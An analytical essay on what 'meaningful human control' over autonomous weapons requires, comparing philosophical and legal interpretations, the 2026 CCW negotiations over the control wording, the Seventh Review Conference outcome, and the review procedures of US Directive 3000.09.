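Philosophers have defined control without requiring a human to be near the weapon in time or space. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A person whose phobia keeps them indoors while somebody outside needs help fails this test, because even a strong reason to go out doesn't move them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which humans act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

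They call one of these tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it depends on what would happen if things were different. For example, the system would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and it would hold fire if their presence gave the humans a reason to do so.

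Good results alone don't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well, but did so by checking for snow in the background. The munition has a comparable weakness. It responds to a signal, so a decoy transmitter would attract it just as a radar would.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must be able to understand both. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while a badly trained commander overestimates it, nobody meets the condition.

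The battery commander is trained, so the munition probably meets the tracing condition. It doesn't meet the tracking condition, because if a tractor stopped next to the radar, the commander would have a reason to call off the strike, but the munition would neither detect the tractor nor change course. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a robot which can start an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control. The munition therefore fails their standard over farmland with villages. It could meet the standard over ground that people have arranged to prevent such situations, much as separate lanes would keep cyclists away from driverless cars.

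Their definition leaves open whose reasons the system must track. They say that a commander who knowingly uses an incapable weapon for an unlawful attack still has control over it, because the weapon does what that commander wants. A commander who doesn't care about the villagers therefore has control over this munition, while one who cares about them lacks it. The philosophers accept this odd result because they regard control as necessary for acceptable conduct but not sufficient, so the careless commander has control and is still guilty. But an inspector couldn't judge whether a commander has control without first settling whose reasons count.

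Umbrello (2021) draws a more permissive conclusion from the same two conditions. It combines tracking and tracing with the control exercised through military planning and finds that "full" autonomy then becomes unproblematic. If so, the combined standard may exclude very little.

### The verdicts compared

| Interpretation | Verdict on the munition | What decides it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
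| ICRAC | Fail | Nobody can watch or abort the attack | Live video, an abort command and a much smaller area |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Pass | What the trained commander knew at launch | Poor intelligence or an untested weapon |
| Roff and Moyes | Undetermined | Whether a two-hour search is one attack | An agreed definition of an attack |
| Ekelhof | Undetermined | Who made which targeting decisions | An agreed threshold |
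| Boulanin and colleagues | Undetermined | How near to civilians a radar could be | A survey of the ground |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fail | The munition can't respond to civilians nearby | An area without civilians |

Of the three undetermined verdicts, the one under Boulanin and colleagues' requirements is the least serious, because facts about the terrain and the warhead can settle it, and courts and commanders deal with gaps like that all the time. The other two require decisions about how long an attack may last and how much distributed control is enough, which no fact about the terrain will establish. Until somebody makes those decisions, each army will decide for itself.

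ICRAC's conditions exclude the most and are the easiest to check, but they would also ban ship defences that almost nobody wants to give up. Boulanin and colleagues' version does best overall on exclusion, agreement and evidence. It would stop an army from sending this munition over a town, which some army will want to do, and it makes clear which facts to collect. Assessors would still disagree about "reasonable certainty" in borderline cases, such as a radar that could park 300 metres from a village.

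### Agreement bought with imprecision

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argues that the phrase is widely supported because there is no agreement on what it means. Crootof imagines three states that interpret it differently. State X requires informed human approval of every action the weapon takes. State Y requires a human who can oversee the weapon and veto its actions. State Z considers the original programming sufficient. All three could sign the same declaration, even though X and Y would have to forbid the radar-hunting munition and Z could launch it.

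Interpretations varied just as widely a decade later. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a range from a person keeping a hand on the trigger to an engineer coding a targeting element during development, and calls the word "meaningful" too vague for practical use.

Crootof nevertheless defends the imprecision. States often accept a general principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A vague standard can also rule out extreme cases immediately and let practice settle the cases in between. Roff and Moyes similarly reply to critics of the word "meaningful" that it only marks a place where policymakers still have to specify what control is necessary. Article 36 (2016) also maintains that it always offered the phrase to structure discussion. According to Roff's later essay, Moyes was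 franker in private and called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate.

This is a persuasive defence of the phrase in 2016, since diplomats needed something to talk about. It is less persuasive as a defence of putting the phrase into a treaty, because somebody would then have to decide what it means. In Crootof's own example, campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal under the general ban on indiscriminate weapons. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, are not inherently indiscriminate. The general standard didn't settle the matter, and the states that wanted the mines gone negotiated a treaty banning them by name. Roff, looking back after ten years of work on human control, sees continued support for the idea but not much clarity, and complains of "sliding goal posts".

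### Control as a means or an end

People disagree about what human control requires partly because they disagree about its purpose. Horowitz and Scharre describe one camp that sees it as a way of designing and using weapons so that attacks comply with international humanitarian law, and another that sees it as a separate requirement. The second camp thinks an attack without human control should be illegal even if it breaks no existing rule.

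Suppose an army has two versions of the munition. With one, an operator approves each strike over a poor video link, and a hundred strikes kill six bystanders. The other works alone, and a hundred strikes kill two. If control is only a means to lawful effects, the army should use the second version, and a standard that forbids it would result in four more bystander deaths per hundred strikes.

Crootof argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions should be minimum requirements, and that states should reject any definition of human control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians for the sake of more control. Roff agrees that it would be perverse to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon just because "there was a human somewhere". Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and argues that, with weapons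 that learn, human control may become unnecessary for compliance with IHL or even hinder it.

The weak point is the casualty figures. The army would need them before the attack, for the kind of terrain and the enemy involved. An enemy who learns how the munition works will also change what the munition encounters. Where nobody has such figures, requiring a person to judge the attack is a reasonable precaution even for someone who cares only about outcomes.

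Roff and Moyes have another answer, which also responds to the complaint that human control adds nothing to existing law. The law requires people to take precautions in each attack, but "attack" can be read broadly. If armies come to treat a month of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack, a single legal judgement will cover all of the strikes, and every army will be able to say that it complied. Requiring human control over attacks at the tactical level is meant to prevent this. The requirement supports the law, so it doesn't depend on control having value in itself. But it only works if somebody limits what counts as one attack, and Roff and Moyes left that limit open.

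Those who think lawful outcomes are not enough usually appeal to responsibility or dignity. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use both, along with compliance with the law, to specify what human control requires.

The argument from responsibility is that when a weapon kills the wrong people, some human must be answerable, and it is unfair to blame a person who had no real control. Crootof doubts that human control ensures someone can be held responsible. A well-informed commander may launch a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody foresaw. International criminal law punishes wilful acts, and nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is guilty even though it is clear who was in charge. For such cases, Crootof proposes "war torts", a system of liability that would compensate victims and make states answer for serious violations.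 If that worked, it would meet much of the demand for accountability without any change to the weapon, but it would not satisfy people who think a particular person should bear the moral burden of a killing.

Dignity is harder to replace with compensation. The objection from dignity is that it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies, however good the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the Holy See among those who hold this view. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany 2025) also looks beyond the usual concern that autonomous weapons will break specific norms of IHL, and considers human rights law as well. Casualty figures can't answer the objection from dignity, and people who don't share the intuition behind it have little reason to accept it.

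The objection applies most clearly to weapons that target people, and Boulanin and colleagues say that ethics may call for additional constraints on those weapons. The radar-hunting munition targets a machine but may well kill the crew beside it, and defenders of dignity would have to say whether that counts as a machine deciding that the crew should die. Even if it does, the principle supports a ban or a human decision before each strike, and gives no basis for choosing between a two-hour search and a six-hour one.

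## The wording negotiated at the United Nations

Governments at the CCW had to put human control into words without agreeing on what it was for. They had already given up "meaningful". The rolling text of 18 December 2025, with which the GGE on LAWS began its last year of work, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Paragraph 6 of its Box III described this as necessary if the use and effects of autonomous weapons are to comply with international law. Under paragraph 7, states "should ensure" it through measures that included:

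- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
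- a defined perimeter, and use against "military objects" only

Delegations reopened nearly all of this in 2026. UNODA (2026) lists the successive documents, ending with the final report. Paragraph numbers changed between documents, so "paragraph 36" referred to the whole passage on control in July but only to the list of measures on 4 September.

| Version | Control paragraphs | State of the wording |
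|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, 6 and 7 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"; five measures |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | 36 | "Human judgement and control"; four measures; no limit to military objectives by nature |
| Chair's suggestions, as debated on 1 September | 35 to 38 | "Control and human judgement"; "directly or indirectly"; no limit on the number of engagements |
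| Revised draft, 3 September | 34 to 37 | Renumbered after the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer |
| Text before adoption, 4 September | 34 to 36 | "Control and human judgement"; measures now in 36 |

Most of the arguments on record come from the afternoon of 1 September, when 29 speakers discussed the chair's suggestions. At six o'clock the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told them they were "not in a very comfortable position". The group then negotiated these paragraphs in informal consultations on the next two evenings.

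### Whose control it is

The chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". Israel welcomed the change. In the United Nations (2026) transcript, its delegate said that presenting the old phrase as a single concept encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel thinks a person can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan or the decision to activate it. Britain supported the change for another reason. It argued that armed forces control their weapons in many ways, of which human mechanisms are only one, but that people must still judge what the law requires.

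Pakistan replied that only people can exercise control, by limiting the weapon's area and duration of operation, setting its target profile and keeping the ability to switch it off. If the text puts "human" before "judgement" but not before "control", readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked the group to link "human" to both words. Sri Lanka feared that if control became a purely technical exercise, it would be exceptionally difficult to hold a commander criminally responsible for an algorithm's failure, because liability for a war crime depends on what the accused intended and knew.

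Some of the states that resisted felt they had already conceded enough. Belgium recalled that it and many others had originally wanted "meaningful human control", and Norway called the phrase that the chair was now reversing the order of "already a major concession". China also wanted the earlier order restored, although it had pressed for a narrow description of the weapons covered.

For example, a drone's software might refuse to fire within 200 metres of any building marked as a school. Under the old phrase, a lawyer would ask who chose the 200 metres and whether that distance suited this attack. Under the new one, a state could avoid those questions by calling the software the "control" and the launch order the "human judgement". The version debated on 1 September made that argument difficult because its next sentence began by stating that human beings exercise such control. Greece accepted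 the new word order for this reason. The change does little harm as long as that sentence stays, and the more serious dispute was over how the sentence should continue.

### Control exercised before launch

The negotiated wording continued with "directly or indirectly". Humans exercise direct control during the attack, for example through a video link and an abort command, and indirect control beforehand, through the weapon's design, the choice of target and limits on area and time. The chair had raised the idea in 2025, when he asked delegations whether humans can sometimes exercise judgement and control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

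An army may launch a loitering munition with no radio link only if indirect control counts and someone has set suitable limits beforehand. Sri Lanka therefore called the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission. It also opposed letting the operational context determine how much control is necessary, since an army could always claim that the battle had changed. Nigeria and Bangladesh could accept the word provided that nobody used it to excuse nominal, remote or merely procedural involvement.

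The ICRC told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This means users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A commander who confines a radar-hunting munition to twenty minutes over open sea meets that condition, but an engineer who wrote the target profile three years earlier doesn't, because the engineer knows nothing about the specific attack.

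Sri Lanka had identified a real gap, but few armies would accept a requirement for real-time control of every weapon. Requiring control over effects is a better way to close the gap. Without some such minimum, the word "indirectly" could cover the most permissive of the three imaginary states in Crootof's example, which regards the original programming as sufficient.

### A judgement made once, or the power to act on it

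The chair's sentence would let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", on the basis of the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. Ireland proposed replacing this condition with a requirement that people, however they exercise control, make the necessary judgement and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon is operating.

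Pakistan explained that the difference was grammatical but had large consequences. "Provided" introduces a condition, and a state that meets the condition has done what the sentence requires. A state could therefore satisfy the whole paragraph by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. That determination would then replace control instead of being the reason for it.

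The United States had suggested that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" meant. If it only meant acting with care and diligence, a diligent commander would comply however little control the weapon allowed. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Inspectors can test capacity on a range, for example by checking whether an abort command works, but investigators need a commander's files and testimony to find out whether the commander took care.

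Israel objected to the chair's condition from the opposite side. It said that IHL does not require a human determination, that the clause might require one for every use, and that this contradicted the idea of indirect control. It wanted the sentence to require only that the use of the weapon "will comply" with IHL. The condition would then cover only the result, so an army could meet it with a weapon that happened to behave lawfully, even if nobody had thought about the particular attack.

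Singapore objected to Ireland's wording because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, and a human probably cannot intervene meaningfully in that time. It also thought that a capacity "throughout the operation" implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's onboard software may be able to call off a strike later than a human could. Finland was willing to consider Ireland's wording without the phrase "throughout the operation of the system".

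Norway didn't think Ireland's wording meant what Singapore feared. It read the wording as requiring only that when the law calls for a judgement, people can apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, the crew of an air-defence battery need not approve each shot. They judge the situation when they switch on the automatic mode. If an airliner then approaches, the law requires a new judgement, and the crew must be able to act on it by switching the mode off.

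Norway also explained that a single determination before activation would sometimes not be enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess as circumstances change. Norway proposed adding this to Ireland's text. Ecuador agreed that a prior human evaluation could not be enough on its own.

The munition searching farmland for two hours passes the chair's test if the commander honestly judged at launch that any strike would be lawful. It fails Ireland's test, read literally, because nobody can communicate with it after launch. Under Norway's interpretation, the answer depends on whether the law would require a fresh judgement during those two hours, and lawyers could well disagree about that. One could argue that a column of refugees entering the area requires a reassessment, so an army that cannot reassess should not launch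 the munition there. Another could reply that the duty to cancel an attack arises only when the danger becomes apparent, which it never does without a video link. Norway's amendment supports the first argument because it ties reassessment to changing circumstances rather than to what the commander learns, but it does not specify how large a change must be to require reassessment.

The United States acknowledged the worry that long periods could pass between a judgement and its effects. It proposed an additional measure, under which forces would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible" and as the law requires. Feasibility is a familiar idea in IHL, but here it raises the question of when to assess it. Once an army has bought munitions without a radio link, recalling one is never feasible, even though buying a model with a link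 might have been. Only a rule that also covers design and purchase would take that into account.

### A list that is neither binding nor optional

Under the December text, states "should ensure" control through the listed measures. In the version debated on 1 September, measures to exercise control and human judgement simply "include, inter alia" the items on the list. Bangladesh thought that wording like this, along with "can limit" and "taking into account", risked making essential safeguards optional.

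The ICRC argued that the listed measures demand little. They set no maximum area or duration, and two of them require only that a user be able to do something, such as limit the weapon's effects or deactivate it. The measures also reflect what armies already do with existing weapons. The ICRC therefore considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case, and warned that this minimum would become meaningless if states presented it as optional.

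Israel saw the same list as a set of practical tools. It suggested saying that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items, because it considered human judgement and control possible means of complying with IHL rather than a separate rule. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

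Norway praised the chair's sentence as "quite clever" because it states neither that the measures are mandatory nor that they are optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but would settle for the chair's version, reasoning that if states couldn't make the measures mandatory, they shouldn't make them optional either. The compromise makes diplomatic sense, but because the word "include" supports both readings, two informed assessors who later apply the text will disagree at the first step. If an army sent out munitions with a narrow target profile but no geographical limit, the ICRC would find a required measure missing, while Israel would say that the profile was enough if every strike complied with IHL.

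The United States made the firmest proposal for a compromise. It listed three measures as always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: use within a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. How thorough these had to be would depend on what was feasible. The United States also found the word "can" too weak, because being able to limit a weapon's effects does not amount to compliance. The three duties add little to existing law, but they would have given an investigator something definite to look for, such as a record that somebody estimated the expected civilian deaths before the launch.

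States also disagreed about individual items on the list. One measure would prevent a weapon from substantially modifying its mission parameters unless a human executes or authorises the change. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be anyone. An employee of the manufacturer, for example, could approve a new mission proposed by the weapon. Belgium therefore asked for "a human operating the system". Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, since software may lawfully update itself within limits people have set in advance. Under that wording, a munition could extend its search from one valley to the next without human approval, as long as the strikes stayed lawful.

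The measure on deactivation drew similar objections. China pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection, and preferred wording about building in such features during development "as needed". The United States rejected the requirement of deactivation "in a timely manner", because IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed instead a duty, taken from the CCW's protocol on mines, to neutralise the weapon, as far as feasible, when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. If civilians arrived while a munition was still searching for radars, this duty would not yet apply, because the munition would still serve its military purpose. Stopping it would depend on the separate measure on intervention.

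China wanted a more sweeping change. It found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive and asked to keep only the types of targets. But a munition over a city for six hours may have the same target profile as one over the sea for twenty minutes, and the references China wanted to delete distinguish the two.

### Two limits that went missing

The July draft still mentioned the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake autonomously. The chair suggested deleting this on the ground that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway accepted that reason but still asked for the mention to be restored. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted it back, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

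A limit on engagements would require a commander to reauthorise a drone after a fixed number of strikes. Norway considered this a very practical way to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with what the commander intended before activation. A drone with four missiles and a limit of one would strike, report back and wait for someone to decide whether the second target still made sense. The limit would also have partly answered the question Roff and Moyes left open, about where one attack ends and another begins. Missiles are easy to count, but people could disagree about "scale", such as whether four strikes in one vehicle park are a smaller operation than two strikes in different villages. The group did not have to agree on a number, because the measure was only that people should set one.

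The other missing limit was on what the weapon may attack. In its August working paper, the ICRC complained that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and cited the rolling texts of May and December 2025 as versions that did. But the December text used the looser phrase "military objects", which isn't the usual legal term and could arguably include an ordinary vehicle that soldiers were using at the time.

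The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while. An army could give a munition the profile of that model of bus and send it to search the roads. The munition could then strike the bus after the troops had got off, because the bus would still match the profile. Limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to tanks, military radars, warships and similar objects would remove much of that danger.

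The restriction would also rule out attacks that armies want to make and that IHL may permit, such as a strike on a pickup truck on which fighters have mounted a machine gun, or on a bridge that supply convoys use. That is presumably part of why it did not last. But an army could still attack these targets with weapons that a person aims. The restriction was also unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can read a target profile before the weapon leaves the factory and see whether it describes buses, so removing it probably reduced certainty more than any other cut to the control measures.

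The ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction in the measures on control, and separately proposed a ban on weapons that target people. Switzerland did not list either as a demand, but said the practical measures had shrunk considerably, "perhaps already too much".

### What states adopted in September

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and told delegates that he had removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2026). Some states could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Belgium said that the only way to build from here was up, but none of the three rejected the text.

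The next day the chair suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a conference finish after its deadline. The report is dated 4 September, but the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair's summary for the committee preparing the Review Conference, transcribed by the United Nations, describes the adopted text as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifying how people exercise them, and listing relevant measures.

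The measures apparently did not become duties. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye wanted to limit the effect of the word "must". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye named six paragraphs that contain the word, including the one on legal reviews but not the two on control and its measures. However, it said that its list was incomplete.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. It lists deleted references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deleting the references to design and development matters for control because engineers decide whether a munition will have a radio link. Without them, it is easier to wait until a weapon exists before judging what is feasible.

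On predictability and reliability, the chair's summary mentions a surviving requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is useful but weaker than the lost wording, because only the lost wording addressed reliability by name. An army could understand very well that one munition in five dives on the wrong target, and the munition would still be unreliable.

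Human Rights Watch also complains that the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law. This change seems smaller. The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed and which follows the convention's preamble. Norway understood the phrase to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. States disagree about that extent, and the phrase does not settle the matter.

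Türkiye also put several interpretations on record, including that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. At the same meeting, the chair recorded the group's understanding of paragraph 25, which describes the weapons covered, but recorded none for the paragraphs on control. The transcripts therefore contain many national statements about "control and human judgement" but no agreed interpretation that a government could use to choose between them in a later dispute.

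Human control can still constrain states even if it is not a new legal standard. The ICRC also derives control over effects from existing law, and it draws fairly demanding conclusions. The problem arises when a state accepts the general principle but reserves every detail for itself. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. If each state alone decides what counts as control, no outsider can show that a state lacks it. Austria warned the same committee against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

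On 1 September, Ukraine's delegate had been unusually candid, saying that control and judgement were still not entirely defined and that leaving them so can be a deliberate strategy if states choose it knowingly. Ukraine wanted to pair the undefined terms with a definite criterion, that someone can determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful. It compared this with the "reasonable military commander" of international criminal law. A court can apply that standard by asking what such a commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, without leaving the answer to the accused or their government.

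The best protection against an extreme interpretation may lie outside the paragraphs on human control. In the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Such a prohibition covers the six-hour munition over a city without anyone having to decide whether the commander's control was direct, indirect or contextually appropriate. It is less effective against the munition over farmland, where the commander can anticipate some effects and not others.

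### The Seventh Review Conference

The September report was only a set of elements, and the treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the campaign for a binding protocol. They wanted to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and, according to JURIST, argued that existing IHL governs the technology.

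The talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The conference gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. States put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, and the GGE is to recommend one or the other.

Most CCW members favoured negotiating a treaty, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though that figure includes states merely open to negotiations.

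The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and his foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate mandate for a treaty. ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

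In September, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). None of them blocked it, but Türkiye and Austria, for example, left Geneva with very different views of what it should lead to.

The Swiss have a point that "elaborating an instrument" goes further than the previous mandate, which allowed only formulating elements of one. But the same states will decide under the same rule, and any of them can still refuse Ireland's clause on capacity or a mandatory list of measures. Leaving open whether the instrument will be binding may make those refusals more likely. States often accept stricter language in a document that doesn't bind them, and precise language in one that does, because then they want to know exactly what they must do. For the next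 two years they won't know which kind of document they are writing. Governments that fear a treaty therefore have reason to resist every strict phrase in case it becomes binding, and those that want one have reason to accept vague phrases now and hope to tighten them later.

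## National rules and who applies them

Until the GGE agrees on more, each government decides for itself what control and human judgement require, usually inside its defence ministry. A vague phrase can still bind people there if it comes with a procedure. For example, a city that allows only "suitable" house extensions restricts hardly anyone. If it also requires three officials to sign the plans after seeing a structural survey, some extensions will never be built, even though "suitable" is still vague. Somebody has to produce the survey, and an auditor can check whether the officials signed.

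The United States has had a procedure like this since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase leaves a lot open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". What is appropriate may differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. People exercise human judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they don't control it manually. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development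 of any particular weapon system".

Some of the directive's other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Engineers can test on a range whether a munition set to search a valley for two hours stays within the valley and stops after two hours. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so it leaves those limits to the commander.

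### Which weapons go to senior officials

An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. It exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator selects each target or specific target group
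- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects

A ship's anti-missile gun is therefore exempt while its crew supervises it, but a version that selected people as targets would need review, as would the radar-hunting munition. The directive's definition of a specific target group includes "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but excludes a particular model of tank. The GGE's chair made much the same distinction in a spoken statement in September 2026, whereas the Pentagon wrote it into the directive.

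The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion leaves out most software that only proposes targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

Two informed assessors would mostly agree on whether a covered weapon needs senior review, but less often on whether its level of human judgement is appropriate. However, the armed service that wants the weapon also makes the first assessment of whether it needs review. The services and defence agencies submit weapons for review and can ask a working group of officials for advice on doubtful cases. Acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, though the directive provides only that this record "should" exist before development and again before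 fielding.

Whether a weapon is reviewed then depends largely on what the service says it intends. A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. An assessor can't establish that from the missile alone, and would need the firing procedures and some assurance that crews follow them.

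Under the directive, commanders need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. An army that got the radar-hunting munition approved for use at sea would probably need a new review before using it over a city.

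### What the reviewers must verify

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three reviewers must approve the weapon each time. They mainly examine designs and plans in the first review and results in the second.

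| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities that allow appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time, area and bystanders | The design respects the intended limits and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item; testers assess performance and unintended engagements |
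| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, a readable interface and clear steps to switch functions on and off |
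| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Some of these entries are easy to check, such as whether lawyers completed a review. The most important one is harder to check because reviewers must verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the vague phrase at the end of the procedure. The directive is also vague about reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and nobody has set a number for those levels.

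The directive would support either refusing or approving the munition that is to search farmland with two villages for two hours. Reviewers could refuse it because nobody can call it off when a tractor stops beside a radar, or approve it because the commander chose the area, the time and a narrow target profile. The directive does ensure that, before they decide, somebody has tested the munition, trained its crew and thought about the villages, all of which an army in a hurry might otherwise skip.

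The reviewers and everyone in the working group are government personnel. Their interests differ, since a policy official worries about allies and an acquisition official about cost, but no outsider takes part in the decision.

Two definitions determine when a weapon needs senior approval. Formal development starts only after considerable design work, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A service can therefore build and test a prototype without senior approval, which is sensible because reviewers need something to assess. But putting the prototype into operational use counts as fielding, whatever the programme is called.

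### Waivers and Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the section that lists what reviewers must verify, which removes the check by somebody outside the service that wants the weapon. The general duty to allow human judgement, the testing requirements and the legal review still apply. The directive doesn't define urgency or put a time limit on a waiver.

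Congress has since required the Defense Department to report such decisions to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, an act for the 2024 financial year requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and to give reasons. The next year's act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires notice of every waiver. None of the three acts gives Congress a vote on a weapon. A Senate panel has since approved further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though committee approval does not make them law.

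The public learns much less. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. The Pentagon has not published a list of the systems its reviewers approved or refused, or of the waivers it granted. Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

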